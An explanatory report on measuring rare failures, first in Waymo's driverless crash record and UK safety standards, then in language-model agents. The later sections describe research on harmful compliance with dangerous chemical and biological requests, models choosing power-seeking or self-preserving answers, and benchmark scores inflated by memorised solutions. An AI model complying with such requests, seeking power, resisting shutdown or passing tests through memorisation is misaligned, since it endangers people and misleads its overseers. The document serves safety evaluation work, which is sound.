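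Britain's proposed standard, a careful and competent driver, has no precise definition. The Department for Transport describes it by five kinds of behaviour: controlling the vehicle, anticipating and reacting to hazards, obeying traffic rules, interacting with other road users and adapting to road conditions. British officials have adapted the framework that driving examiners use. The Dutch vehicle authority is considering a similar approach for lane keeping systems, and defines a careful and competent driver as someone good enough to enter training as a driving examiner.

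An examiner would fail a car for following too closely even without a collision, so this approach catches careless driving that a comparison with a reference driver misses. But it depends more on judgement than a simulation with published constants does, and an examiner can watch only a few trips. Rare failures may never occur during an assessment, which undermines the department's assumption that if each vehicle behaves like a careful and competent driver, the whole fleet will be as safe as such drivers.

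The consultation on ten draft principles closed on 9 September 2026, according to CMS's *UK Government consults on safety principles for automated vehicles*. A summary of government correspondence by Beyond the Vote (2026) gives late 2027 as the expected date for the full British framework. The Act also requires the principles to aim for safer roads overall and the transport secretary to assess the self-driving fleet's performance every year, for which the government will need data on how the cars perform in service.

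## Waymo's driverless record

Waymo's taxis in the United States are one of the few driverless fleets that have driven far enough to be judged by their crashes. Waymo publishes their record on its Safety Impact Data Hub. The latest figures show that the taxis had driven 271.3 million rider-only miles by the end of June 2026, meaning miles on public roads with no human driver in the vehicle. About 92 million of these were in Phoenix, 82 million in the San Francisco Bay Area, 67 million in Los Angeles, 21 million in Austin and 9 million in Atlanta.

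The table compares Waymo's crashes per million miles with a benchmark rate for human drivers in the same cities. The last two columns convert Waymo's published rates and percentages into numbers of crashes.

| Outcome | Waymo's rate | Human benchmark | Reduction | Crashes at the human rate | Waymo's crashes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% | 58 | 3 |
| Any injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% | 1,024 | 183 |
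| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% | 437 | 80 |

Multiplying the rounded rate of 0.21 by 271.3 gives 57 serious crashes, and the unrounded figures give 58. Two of Waymo's three serious crashes happened in San Francisco and one in Phoenix.

### Finding comparable crashes

Figures for human drivers come from police reports, while Waymo's come from reports it must file with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road safety regulator. Waymo's reports include far smaller incidents. In 41% of the collisions it reported with other vehicles or objects, each vehicle's speed changed by less than one mile per hour. People seldom call the police about such a small bump, so counting every reported contact would make Waymo look much worse than it is.

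Waymo therefore compares only crashes with injuries or airbag deployments, which both sources record fairly well. A crash counts as an injury crash if anyone inside or outside the Waymo claims to have been hurt. For serious injuries, the company requests the police report and counts the crash if the police recorded an incapacitating injury or a death, because the human benchmark uses the same police codes. The category has to include deaths because otherwise a car whose crashes killed people instead of injuring them would look safe. If a police report hasn't arrived by publication, Waymo marks the crash "unknown", so the count of three serious crashes could rise. Even ten more would leave Waymo with 13 against 58.

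Waymo stopped publishing comparisons of its minor crashes with those of human drivers after the reporting rule changed, because no human statistics follow the new rule. Since June 2025, companies have had to report a crash without injuries only if it caused more than $1,000 of damage, involved a single vehicle, or began with their own car striking something (Waymo, 2025). The change doesn't affect the three outcomes in the table.

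Crash rates also depend on whether crashes or crashed vehicles are counted. In 2022 American police recorded about 5.9 million crashes involving 10.5 million vehicles, over 3.2 trillion miles of driving. That is 1.9 crashes and 3.3 crashed vehicles per million miles. A taxi company records a crash whenever one of its cars is in one, so its rate should be compared with the 3.3. If the 1.9 were used instead, a fleet exactly as safe as human drivers would seem to crash almost twice as often as they do.

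Waymo leaves out crashes in which nothing touched its car or its car was legally parked, because police data also exclude such vehicles. The comparison would therefore omit a crash in which two other cars collided while avoiding a Waymo that had stopped abruptly.

### Adjusting the human rate

NHTSA estimates that people don't report 32% of injury crashes to the police. Waymo corrects for this by dividing the police-reported injury rate by 0.68, which raises the benchmark by 47%. Without the correction, its 82% reduction in injury crashes would be 74%. The 32% is a national estimate given without a margin of error, and Waymo acknowledges that the true figure may differ from city to city. Waymo doesn't correct the benchmarks for serious injuries and airbag deployments, so if some of those crashes also go unreported, the table understates Waymo's advantage.

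The second adjustment is for location. Waymo takes human crash data from the counties where it operates, leaves out freeways and anything other than passenger vehicles, and then weights the result by where its own cars drive:

benchmark = Σ (share of Waymo's miles in area i) × (human crash rate in area i)

Suppose human drivers in a city have six injury crashes per million miles in the centre and two in the suburbs, and do 20% of their driving in the centre. Their average is 2.8. A taxi fleet that does 70% of its driving in the centre should be compared with 4.8, the average human drivers would have with that mix of driving. If the fleet has three injury crashes per million miles, its rate is above the city average but 38% below the human rate for the same mix.

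Crash rates are higher late at night, but Waymo can't adjust for the time of day in the same way, because the human mileage figures are annual averages.

The choice of benchmark matters most in San Francisco, where an error would noticeably change the overall result. Waymo's injury rate varies little between cities, from 0.52 per million miles in Austin to 0.86 in Los Angeles, but the human benchmark ranges from 1.95 in Phoenix to 6.71 in San Francisco. San Francisco therefore accounts for 54% of the injury crashes that human drivers would have had over the same miles, though only 30% of the miles were driven there.

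### A second count from the insurance institute

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research organisation funded by insurers, handled under-reporting differently. In *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) read the crash descriptions that driverless car companies had filed with NHTSA and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported each crash to the police if the car had had no expensive sensors or famous name. Two of the three researchers had to agree, and they settled the remaining cases by discussion.

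The researchers began with 1,692 records from July 2021 to December 2024. They removed the many duplicates, along with incidents on private property, incidents with the automation switched off and events that weren't crashes, which left 736. They classed 159 of these as reportable or possibly reportable, and 64 of the 159 involved a Waymo with no human driver.

Waymo drove about 50 million miles without a driver in that period and had 1.28 reportable crashes per million miles. Human drivers in the same urban areas had 4.06, so Waymo's rate was 68% lower, with a 95% interval from 60% to 75%. It was 76% lower in Phoenix, 71% lower in Los Angeles and 35% lower in San Francisco. In Austin it was 3% higher, based on two crashes in 555,000 miles, compared with 1.9 expected at the human rate. With so few crashes, this is almost no evidence about Waymo's safety there, since its true rate could have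 been anywhere from 87% lower than the human rate to nearly four times as high. By June 2026 Waymo had driven 21 million miles in the city and had about 11 injury crashes, compared with 68 expected at the benchmark rate it uses.

Deciding what a reasonable person would report is subjective, but a few borderline cases wouldn't change the overall result. To match the human rate, Waymo would have needed about 203 reportable crashes instead of 64. That would mean the researchers misjudged 139 of the 308 driverless Waymo incidents they classed as too minor to report.

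Teoh and colleagues also found that the companies' reports mentioned police involvement in 68% of the crashes the researchers classed as reportable, 42% of the doubtful ones and 16% of the rest. They suggest that their method may therefore overstate how many crashes people would report. But across all three groups, those percentages amount to about 180 incidents with police involvement, slightly more than the 159 they counted. Raising Waymo's rate in proportion would reduce its advantage from 68% to about 64%.

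Differences between the roads are harder to account for. Nearly half of Waymo's crashes happened where the speed limit was 25 miles per hour or lower, compared with 8% of the human ones. The study excluded freeways for both, but mileage figures by speed limit don't exist, so the researchers could not compare drivers on equally slow streets. The human figures for San Francisco also include Oakland and other surrounding places, whereas Waymo drove mainly in the city itself.

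This mismatch probably explains much of the disagreement about San Francisco. Teoh and colleagues found 1.27 police-reported injury crashes per million miles for human drivers there, while Waymo's benchmark is 6.71. The correction for under-reporting accounts for a factor of about 1.5. The remaining factor of 3.6 is presumably because Waymo concentrates on the city's busiest streets. In Phoenix, where the two benchmarks are 1.33 and 1.95, the correction explains the whole difference.

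Even if the institute's lower rates replaced Waymo's benchmark in all four cities, with no allowance for unreported crashes or busier streets, Waymo's injury-crash rate through June 2026 would still be about 53% below the human rate. The finding that Waymo's rate is lower is therefore well supported, but the size of the difference depends heavily on the benchmark.

### Three serious crashes instead of 58

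Waymo gives two kinds of 95% interval. The first, for its own crash rate, uses the Poisson distribution, which describes counts of rare, independent events. With three crashes, the lower limit is the rate at which the chance of three or more is 2.5%, and the upper limit is the rate at which the chance of three or fewer is 2.5%. These limits correspond to 0.6 and 8.8 crashes over the whole distance, a reduction of 85% to 99% compared with 58 crashes.

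The second interval is for the ratio r between Waymo's rate and the human rate. Let W be Waymo's miles and H the human miles. If someone picks a crash at random from both groups, the probability that it is one of Waymo's is

q = r·W / (r·W + H)

The Clopper–Pearson method gives confidence limits for q, and solving for r converts them into limits on the ratio. Human drivers cover so many miles that almost all the uncertainty comes from Waymo's data. In an example on the hub with 34 Waymo crashes, the interval hardly changes once the human mileage exceeds 100 million miles.

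If Waymo's cars had serious crashes at the benchmark rate, the chance of three or fewer would be about two in 10²¹. This calculation assumes the benchmark is correct, which the San Francisco figures give reason to doubt. But even if the benchmark were five times too high, the expected number of serious crashes would be about 12, and the chance of three or fewer would be only 0.3%. The evidence is conclusive that Waymo has fewer serious crashes than the average human driver on such streets.

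The evidence does not support the same conclusion about deaths. At the national rate in the RAND study, 1.09 per 100 million miles, human driving would cause about three deaths over Waymo's distance. At least one person has died in a crash with a Waymo. If that is the only death, human drivers would have had a 20% chance of causing one death or none over the same distance.

The national rate is also a poor match, since it includes freeways and country roads. Teoh and colleagues' data allow a closer comparison, with 2.2 human-driven vehicles in fatal crashes per 100 million miles on ordinary roads in their four urban areas. That rate would mean about six over Waymo's distance. Waymo's category of serious crashes includes deaths, so at most three of the crashes it counted were fatal. At the human rate, there would be a 15% chance of three or fewer fatal crashes and a 1.7% chance of one or none.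 The evidence for fewer deaths is therefore weak to moderate, depending on the actual number. Waymo doesn't publish a separate comparison for deaths, because it hasn't driven enough miles for a statistically significant one.

Waymo's total is very close to the 275 million miles that RAND gave as the shortest test that could show a car matches the human death rate. But RAND assumed no deaths and a car that never changed. With one death, the distance rises to about 435 million miles. Waymo has also kept updating its software, and it drove more than four-fifths of its miles after the end of 2024.

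### Who hit whom

Waymo counts every crash in these comparisons, whoever was at fault. It publishes no fault information because, it says, fault is a legal question. Crash types still provide some evidence about causes. The table compares Waymo's injury crashes with the number that human drivers would have had at the benchmark rate.

| Type of crash | At the human rate | Waymo | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
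| Single vehicle | 72 | 2 | 97% |
| Vehicles meeting at a junction | 404 | 15 | 96% |
| Pedestrian | 93 | 7 | 93% |
| Cyclist | 65 | 9 | 86% |
| Vehicles side by side | 68 | 12 | 82% |
| Motorcyclist | 43 | 8 | 82% |
| Follow-on from an earlier collision | 55 | 23 | 59% |
| Rear-end | 169 | 88 | 48% |

Rear-end crashes fell least and make up almost half of Waymo's injury crashes, compared with a sixth for human drivers. A car can nearly always avoid hitting the vehicle in front, but it has much less control over whether it is hit from behind.

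Teoh and colleagues' data separate two-vehicle rear-end crashes by which vehicle struck the other. A Waymo ran into another vehicle twice, a rate 91% below that of human drivers. Another vehicle ran into a Waymo 13 times, a rate 40% below the human one. The interval for the second figure runs from 65% lower to 3% higher, so it is uncertain whether Waymos are hit from behind less often than other cars.

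Airbag data support the same conclusion. Excluding Atlanta, for which Waymo gives no figure, an airbag deployed in 78 crashes, but one deployed in the Waymo itself in only about 13 of them. Front airbags usually deploy in a vehicle whose front end hits something, so the second vehicle probably ran into the Waymo in many of the other crashes.

Blame is harder to establish than who struck whom. Teoh and colleagues judged that the Waymo was the main contributor to five of its 64 crashes and possibly to another five. Counting all ten, Waymo's rate is 0.2 crashes per million miles. They didn't judge blame in the human drivers' crashes, but if one driver was mainly to blame for each, human drivers would have been to blame for about two crashes per million miles, and Waymo's rate would be about 90% lower.

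Insurance claims give another measure of fault. Liability insurance pays for harm to other people when the insured driver is legally responsible, although insurers sometimes settle a claim without establishing who was at fault. Di Lillo, Gode and colleagues (2024), in a study led by the insurer Swiss Re, compared claims against Waymo with those against human drivers. Waymo reports that, across 3.8 million miles, property damage claims were 76% lower and there were no injury claims. In a later study of 25 million miles, property damage claims were 88% lower and injury claims 92% lower, so the lack of injury claims in the first study was partly a result of its short distance. Compared with human drivers in cars from model years 2018 to 2021, which have newer safety features, the reductions were 86% and 90%. Waymo took part in this research.

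| What is counted | Waymo's miles | Waymo's rate against the human rate |
|---|---|---|
| Injury crashes, whoever caused them | 271 million | 82% lower |
| Police-reportable crashes, whoever caused them | 50 million | 68% lower |
| Rear-end crashes in which another vehicle hit the Waymo | 50 million | 40% lower |
| Rear-end crashes in which the Waymo hit another vehicle | 50 million | 91% lower |
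| Liability claims for property damage | 25 million | 88% lower |
| Liability claims for injuries | 25 million | 92% lower |

Measures of fault generally make Waymo look better, because they exclude most of the crashes that other people caused. They are useful for judging how carefully the car drives. Counting all crashes is a better way to judge whether replacing human drivers with Waymos prevents injuries, and it would also show whether other people often hit the cars when the cars weren't at fault.

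A fatal crash in September 2025 shows how much the choice between counting all crashes and counting by fault can matter when events are rare. *Data: Waymo robotaxis in Phoenix crash less than humans* (2026) reports that a motorcyclist ran into the back of a Waymo and fell onto the road, where an oncoming car hit the rider and drove off. A count of all fatal crashes includes this one, but a count based on fault would probably leave it out, which might reduce Waymo's number of deaths from one to zero. Under Mobileye's rules, the rider would normally be responsible for following too closely. Whether a competent driver in the Waymo's place could have prevented the collision depends on whether and why the Waymo braked suddenly.

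### Is the average driver a fair comparison?

Streetsblog USA's *Report Waymo surpasses the way too low human driver safety bar* (2026) makes the common objection that the average human driver sets too low a bar. Teoh and colleagues agree that a crash rate lower than human drivers' doesn't by itself make a car safe. Waymo replies that it is measuring its effect on current road safety, and that nobody can calculate the crash rate of sober, attentive drivers because nobody knows how many miles they drive. It points instead to its simulated comparisons with an attentive driver.

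The objection casts more doubt on the size of Waymo's advantage than on whether it exists. If careful drivers had half as many injury crashes as the average driver, Waymo's 82% reduction would become 64%. To match Waymo, careful drivers would need less than a fifth of the average rate of injury crashes, and about one-nineteenth of the average rate of serious-injury crashes.

Another objection is that a taxi between passengers has nobody inside to be hurt. Of the Waymos in the institute's 64 crashes, 33 were occupied and 31 were empty. There was a known or possible injury in 15 of the crashes with occupied cars and six of those with empty ones. If injuries had been as common in the crashes with empty cars, the total number of injury crashes would have been about 29 instead of 21. Raising Waymo's current injury count by the same proportion would reduce its advantage from 82% to about 75%. This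 assumes that occupied and empty cars have otherwise similar crashes. Waymo replies that its counts include people outside the car, and that its airbags deploy whether or not anyone is inside. The 82% reduction in airbag crashes supports its claim that empty cars explain only a small part of the benefit.

Waymo's taxis might also cause more crashes by adding traffic. Their injury crash rate is 18% of the benchmark, so where they replace human driving, they would have to cover more than five times as many miles to have as many injury crashes. Waymo's claim that it would have to increase total driving by more than 80% to cancel its benefit is therefore wrong. Where the taxis replace a bus ride, or provide a trip that nobody would otherwise have made, every mile adds some risk. The effect on a whole city depends on the share of each kind of trip, which crash rates per mile don't measure.

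Waymo's cars can request advice from human staff in confusing situations, and the company says this help is part of why it has been able to expand safely. The crash rates therefore reflect the software and its remote helpers together, and don't show how safe the software would be without that help.

### Faults that a good average can hide

In May 2026 Waymo stopped using freeways in Phoenix and other cities because it needed to improve how its cars dealt with construction sites. The problem had not shown up in Phoenix's crash statistics, since *Data* reports that NHTSA's records contained no Waymo incidents connected with freeway construction there.

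The hub's comparison could not have shown this anyway, because it covers only surface streets. Waymo says it has driven too few freeway miles for a useful comparison, although Scanlon, McMurry and colleagues (2025) have already calculated separate freeway benchmarks from police data in four states.

Even on roads the comparison covers, a serious fault can barely change the average. Suppose one unusual situation makes up 0.1% of Waymo's miles, and its cars have injury crashes there at 20 times their normal rate, or about 13 per million miles. That is more than three times the human average, but Waymo's overall rate would rise only from 0.67 to 0.68, and the reduction would still round to 82%.

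Individual investigations can find faults of this kind. Teoh and colleagues mention that the National Transportation Safety Board is examining a crash in which a Waymo hit a nine-year-old in a school zone and caused minor injuries. Such a crash adds one to a small count of pedestrian injuries in the statistics, but investigators can also ask whether the car should have been driving more slowly near a school.

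Averages are also slow to reveal a bad update. Waymo has had about one serious crash per 90 million miles. If a new version were five times as dangerous and the fleet drove ten million miles with it, there would still be a 58% chance of no serious crash. By the zero-failure bound, it takes about 14 million miles without a serious crash to show that a new version is safer than the human benchmark. The fleet drives millions of miles a week, so that might take only weeks. Showing that the version is as safe as Waymo's past average would take 271 million miles without a serious crash.

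Waymo replies that researchers often combine versions when they study a safety technology, because dividing the miles would leave too few crashes to analyse. It approves new software by testing each version against set criteria and using a safety case, a structured argument supported by evidence, to justify driving without a human. It doesn't rely on the hub for approval, but uses the road record afterwards to check that process.

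A good record over many updates is evidence that Waymo's approval process usually works, so it supports the belief that the next version will be no worse than the last. Zhao and colleagues' Bayesian method for assessing new versions relies on that belief, but it shows that even a small doubt about it can require many more miles of driving.

Outsiders need data to make such checks. In IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), the institute's president, David Harkey, says the current system "isn't good enough to allow continuous monitoring of a large-scale expansion". Teoh and colleagues want companies to be required to report their driverless miles by month and location. Waymo publishes its mileage voluntarily, but its competitors publish little or none, so nobody outside those companies can calculate their crash rates per mile.

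## Language-model agents: rare failures and faulty tests

A language-model agent is a program in which a language model chooses each action, such as which file to edit or which tool to use. Testers can run an agent thousands of times a day, so they collect trials far faster than Waymo collects miles. But many of those trials repeat the same few tasks. Popular models also answer so many queries that even very rare failures happen every day.

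### Why identical runs end differently

A language model calculates a probability for every possible next token, which is a word or part of a word. The software usually draws one token at random according to these probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats. A setting called temperature controls how random the draw is, and at zero the software always takes the most probable token. An agent's early choices affect all its later ones. If it opens a different file first, it reads different text and may write a different program. If a task takes 50 steps and each step carries a 1% chance of a mistake the agent can't undo, the agent will complete the task only about 60% of the time.

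*AgentAssay* (Bhardwaj, 2026) lists other reasons why runs differ, including delays in the agent's tools and changes to the model itself. In one example, an agent routes 93% of customer support tickets correctly on Monday but only 71% on Wednesday, because the supplier updated the model without telling anyone. In a sample of ten tickets a day, that is a drop from about nine correct to about seven, which could easily happen by chance.

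### Many runs of a few tasks

Suppose an agent always succeeds on 97% of tasks and always fails on the other 3%. A tester who picks one task at random and runs it 299 times has a 97% chance of seeing no failures, and might then use the zero-failure bound to claim a failure rate below 1%. If the tester instead picked 299 different tasks at random and ran them once each, the chance of seeing no failures would be about one in 9,000.

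Most agents are less consistent than this, so repeated runs of a task do add some information. Let ρ be the share of the variation in results that comes from differences between tasks. If a tester runs each of k tasks m times, the test is worth about

k·m / (1 + (m − 1)·ρ)

independent runs. With 20 tasks, 50 runs of each and ρ = 0.5, the 1,000 runs are worth about 39. Doubling the runs of each task hardly changes this figure, whereas doubling the number of tasks doubles it.

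Ahmadi Achachlouei allows for this in a planned study of agents that help banks check their financial models. The study has 12 unrelated cases, each in two variants, and he counts each case as one trial. If no failures occurred, counting the variants separately would lower the upper bound on the failure rate from 22% to 12% without justification.

*Self-Upgrading Embodied Agents* (2026) compares an agent that has edited itself with the unedited version, using 48 runs of each task. The researchers planned in writing, before the experiment began, to treat each task as one data point. The edited agent completed 45.2% of its runs and the unedited one 41.6%, a difference of 3.6 percentage points with a 95% interval from 1.9 to 5.2. Both versions attempted the same tasks, which makes a small difference easier to detect.

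### One failure in a million queries

If a model fails on one query in a million, a billion queries will produce about 1,000 failures. A tester who tries 10,000 queries has a 99% chance of seeing no failures. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) gives a more extreme example, in which one prompt in a hundred million makes a chat model comply with a request it should refuse. A test of a million prompts would probably contain no such prompt, while ten billion prompts from users would contain about a hundred.

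A failure can be rare because few queries trigger it, or because a query triggers it only occasionally. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) studied the second kind in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*. They gave 313 harmful requests to five fairly small models trained to refuse such requests, and used no tricks to get around that training. The table shows the share of requests that led to at least one harmful answer.

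| Model | One answer at temperature zero | 10,000 random answers |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

Another language model judged the answers, and Angell and colleagues acknowledge that such judges make mistakes. With 10,000 answers to each request, a judge that wrongly classed one harmless answer in 10,000 as harmful would, through its errors alone, make about 63% of requests appear to produce harm. The result for Olmo suggests that the judge was more accurate than this. If it is equally reliable for all five models, it wrongly classes at most about one answer in 50,000 as harmful, so most of the increase for the two Llama models and Qwen is real.

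### Forecasting the worst query

In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) try to predict failures too rare to appear in a test. For each test query, they measure the elicitation probability, which is the probability that the model's answer shows the unwanted behaviour. This can be measurable even if the query has never produced a bad answer, because the model computes the exact probability of any particular sentence.

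They convert each probability into a score, ψ = −ln(−ln p), and look at the highest scores. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample, shows that under fairly general conditions such values follow one of three types of distribution. Jones and colleagues assume the type called Gumbel. If S(ψ) is the share of queries that score above ψ, then for high scores

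ln S(ψ) = a·ψ + b

is approximately true. They fit this straight line to the ten highest scores in the test and extend it. The worst of n queries is roughly a one-in-n query, so setting S to 1/n gives its forecast score:

ψ(n) = −(ln n + b) / a

where a is negative. Suppose the line fitted to a test of 1,000 queries puts the one-in-100 query at a probability of 10⁻⁶ and the one-in-1,000 query at 10⁻⁴. The exponent has shrunk from 6 to 4, a factor of 1.5, and on a straight line it shrinks by the same factor each time the number of queries grows tenfold.

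| Number of queries | Elicitation probability of the worst one |
|---|---|
| 100 | 0.0001% |
| 1,000 | 0.01% |
| 10,000 (forecast) | 0.2% |
| 100,000 (forecast) | 1.7% |
| 1,000,000 (forecast) | 6.5% |

Small risks from individual queries can also add up to a large one. If users send 100,000 queries and each has a one in 100,000 chance of a bad answer, the chance of at least one is 63%. Jones and colleagues forecast this combined risk too, by sampling elicitation probabilities from the test results and the extended line.

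Their main experiments used requests for instructions on making 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. For each substance, they measured the probability of one specific harmful answer in two Claude models and their base versions. From tests of 100 to 1,000 queries, they forecast the highest probability among 10,000 to 90,000 queries. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. This rose to 86% when they used 900 queries to forecast 90,000.

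The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50. If that average covers the same forecasts as the earlier 72% figure, the remaining forecasts must have been wrong by a typical factor of at least 3,000. The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fits a bell curve to all the scores. Forecasts that are too low are more dangerous because they make a developer overconfident.

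A single fixed answer is a crude measure, since a model can give the same instructions in many ways. In a smaller experiment with Claude 3.5 Haiku, the researchers sampled 100 or more answers to each query and counted those containing a key word. The average error was 0.17 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 1.5. They also tested whether different standing instructions would make a model choose power-seeking or self-preserving answers to multiple-choice questions. The forecast probabilities were off by 0.05 on average, but by 0.14 when no instruction in the test had made the bad answer the more likely one, which is when a forecast is most useful.

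These forecasts extend at most three orders of magnitude beyond the test, and they assume that later queries resemble the test queries. In the example in the table, suppose one query in 50,000 is in a language in which the model has a 50% chance of giving a harmful answer. A test of 1,000 queries has a 98% chance of containing none of these, in which case the forecast for 100,000 queries would still be 1.7%. But those 100,000 queries would contain about two in that language, and the worst elicitation probability would probably be 50%.

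Schwarzer and Niekum used real prompts that had been marked as toxic to forecast the highest probability that a model's response would begin with an offensive word. They tested eleven models, and the forecasts were too low for all of them. A forecast can fail because the test missed a rare kind of query or because the scores don't follow a straight line. Even when they do, the forecast can be wrong because the ten highest scores in a small test vary by chance.

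They propose training the model until the simple forecast works. They repeatedly split a large set of inputs into a small test and a large simulated deployment, and adjust the model to reduce the forecast's error. In a game where the model must keep a password secret, this reduced the squared error on new tasks by a factor of about 60. It also lowered the worst-case risk about as much as training directly for safety did. The training can use only the inputs the developer has, so the forecast could still fail on a kind of query missing from that set.

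### Probabilities too small to sample

Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, estimate how often a random input makes a model produce one particular token, whereas Jones and colleagues forecast the most dangerous query. Wu and Hilton run their models at temperature zero, so the same input always produces the same output and only the input is random.

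The researchers used small models with one, two or four layers, and tokens with probabilities between one in 100,000 and one in a billion. To get reference values for these probabilities, they ran each model on about 4.3 billion (2³²) random inputs. Each estimation method could run the model only about 65,500 (2¹⁶) times, too few for ordinary sampling to find even the most common of these tokens reliably. The reference values are rough for the rarest tokens, because a token with a probability of one in a billion would appear only about four times in 4.3 billion runs, which leaves a margin of error of about 50%.

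In one group of methods, the researchers used importance sampling, choosing inputs that made the target token more common. In the other, they extrapolated from the model's activations, the numbers computed inside the network. For the best extrapolation method, they split the activations from each run into two uncorrelated parts, then combined every first part with every second part. This turns 65,500 runs into about 4.3 billion artificial ones, but the estimate is right only if the two parts are truly independent.

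Both approaches beat ordinary sampling, and importance sampling gave the better estimates. But importance sampling has to find inputs that cause the behaviour, which can be infeasible. Wu and Hilton give the example of a model that computes a cryptographic hash, a scrambled code for its input. Finding an input that produces a given hash is infeasible, but the probability of that hash is easy to calculate by treating the code as random. A model's dangerous behaviour could be similarly hard to trigger on purpose, so they remain interested in the approach that uses activations.

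Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, report that importance sampling often estimates the rarest probabilities as exactly zero because it finds no input that produces the event. The method that recombines activations avoids this but tends to overestimate. Their own method moves towards the rare event in stages. If one case in ten passes each stage, nine stages reach a probability of one in a billion. When they penalised overestimates and underestimates similarly, their method was more accurate than recombining activations in two of the three models and about equal in the third. When they penalised underestimates much more heavily, recombining activations could do better because it erred on the safe side by overestimating.

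Angell and colleagues extend importance sampling to whole answers from larger models. They add a direction to the model's activations that makes harmful answers more likely, then sample from this altered model and reweight the answers. Their estimates matched those from ordinary sampling but used 10 to 20 times fewer answers. They checked this against 10,000 ordinary answers per request, which provides little evidence about probabilities far below one in 10,000.

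The estimated probability that Phi-4 would answer one request harmfully rose from 5 × 10⁻¹² to 1.5 × 10⁻³ after another model made small changes to the request's wording, without trying to defeat the safety training. An estimate for one wording is therefore a poor guide to how the model will respond when other users word the same request differently.

Angell and colleagues then used 30% of their 7,725 reworded requests to forecast the worst risk in the remaining 70%, and the forecasts were accurate. But the requests were 25 versions each of only 309 originals. If the split was random across all of them, as the description suggests, nearly every request in the larger group had another version of the same original in the smaller one. That would have made the test much easier than forecasting the risk from new requests.

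Other recent methods leave the model unchanged. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (2026) starts many answers and uses more of its computing time to continue those that seem to be heading towards the rare event. In *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models*, Dorman, Gillman and colleagues (2026) use a random walk through possible answers that favours unusual ones. According to Angell and colleagues, that paper's experiments concern how readable a small story-writing model's text is, so they don't yet show how well the method finds safety failures.

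### Deciding whether an update made an agent worse

Developers often only need to know whether a new version fails noticeably more often than the old one. The statistician Abraham Wald devised the sequential probability ratio test for this kind of choice in the 1940s. The tester checks the evidence after every run and stops as soon as it is strong enough to decide.

Suppose the old version failed on 1% of tasks, and the developer wants to reject an update that fails on 3%. After f failures and s successes, the results are

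(0.03 / 0.01)^f × (0.97 / 0.99)^s

times as probable at a failure rate of 3% as at 1%. Each failure triples this ratio, and each success lowers it by about 2%. For a 5% chance of error on each side, the limits are 0.95/0.05 = 19 and its inverse, 1/19. The tester rejects the update if the ratio reaches 19 and accepts it if the ratio falls to 1/19. With no failures, that takes 145 successful runs in a row.

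| Failures so far | Successes needed to accept | Reject if successes so far are at most |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 145 | – |
| 1 | 199 | – |
| 2 | 252 | – |
| 3 | 306 | 17 |
| 4 | 360 | 71 |

One failure raises the number of successes required by 54, and three failures in the first 20 runs are enough to reject the update. A test fixed at 99 runs could also rule out a 3% failure rate at 95% confidence, but only if no run failed. Wald's test can continue after a failure, and its limits already allow for checking the results after every run.

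If the update's true failure rate is 1%, the test takes about 290 runs on average, and if it is 3%, about 200. A fixed-length test with the same error rates needs about 500 runs. The saving is smaller for an update that fails on about 2% of tasks, because it takes more runs to decide between the two rates. Such an update could be accepted or rejected, so the developer has to decide beforehand how large an increase in the failure rate is unacceptable.

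Bhardwaj applies Wald's sequential test to agents and allows a third verdict, "inconclusive", when the budget runs out before the evidence reaches a limit. He estimates that detecting a drop of ten percentage points takes about 100 runs per task with a fixed-length test. At $5 to $15 a run, checking 50 tasks would cost $25,000 to $75,000. In his experiments with five models and three kinds of task, the sequential test needed 78% fewer runs. The experiments' 7,605 runs cost $227 in total, or about three cents each, so they don't show how the method performs on long and expensive tasks.

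He also compares records of how the agent worked, such as which tools it used. This comparison detected 86% of the changes in a setting where pass and fail results detected none. But an agent can change the way it works without getting worse, so a developer would still have to check whether the change matters.

Newer tests relax some of Wald's conditions. *CELEUS* (2026) replaces his ratio with an e-process, a running measure of evidence against a hypothesis. If a tester rejects the hypothesis only when this measure reaches 20, the chance of ever rejecting a true hypothesis is at most 5%, however often they check. *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* (2026) applies the same idea to auditors who choose each test after seeing earlier results, as people do when they search for a model's weaknesses.

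*Knowing When to Stop* (2026) uses a Bayesian method that ends testing once the estimate is precise enough. In Bayesian statistics, the conclusion depends on the data and the prior, not on the rule for ending the test. The method still assumes that the tasks come in random order and that the model stays the same, which would be false if the supplier updated the model without notice.

*Sequential Consensus for Multi-Agent LLM Debates* (2026) uses Wald's test for another purpose, to decide when several agents should stop debating a question. In simulations, the test stopped the debate after 2.4 rounds on average and was right 98.3% of the time. The simulations drew each round's score independently, whereas agents in a real debate respond to what the others have just said.

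Wald's test also needs independent trials. A tester who collects the 145 successes by running one task 145 times has shown only that the update can do that task.

### Failures caused by the test

In February 2026 OpenAI published an audit of SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real programming problems that developers use to compare coding agents. A separate program tests each solution and records whether it passes. OpenAI examined 138 problems that models often failed and found that at least 59.4% had tests that reject correct solutions. For example, a test can require the exact wording of an error message that the problem never mentions.

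At least 82 of the 500 problems, about 16%, were therefore faulty. Suppose an agent scores 80%, and its 100 failures include all 82 faulty problems. If its solutions to those 82 were correct, it failed only 18 problems, a failure rate of 3.6% instead of 20%. Nobody can tell from the score alone how many of the failures are the agent's fault.

The audit also found that the training data of leading models included some of the problems. This makes scores too high, while faulty tests make them too low, and there is no reason to expect the two errors to cancel. They can also interact, since a model that has memorized the original programmer's solution could pass a test that rejects every other correct answer.

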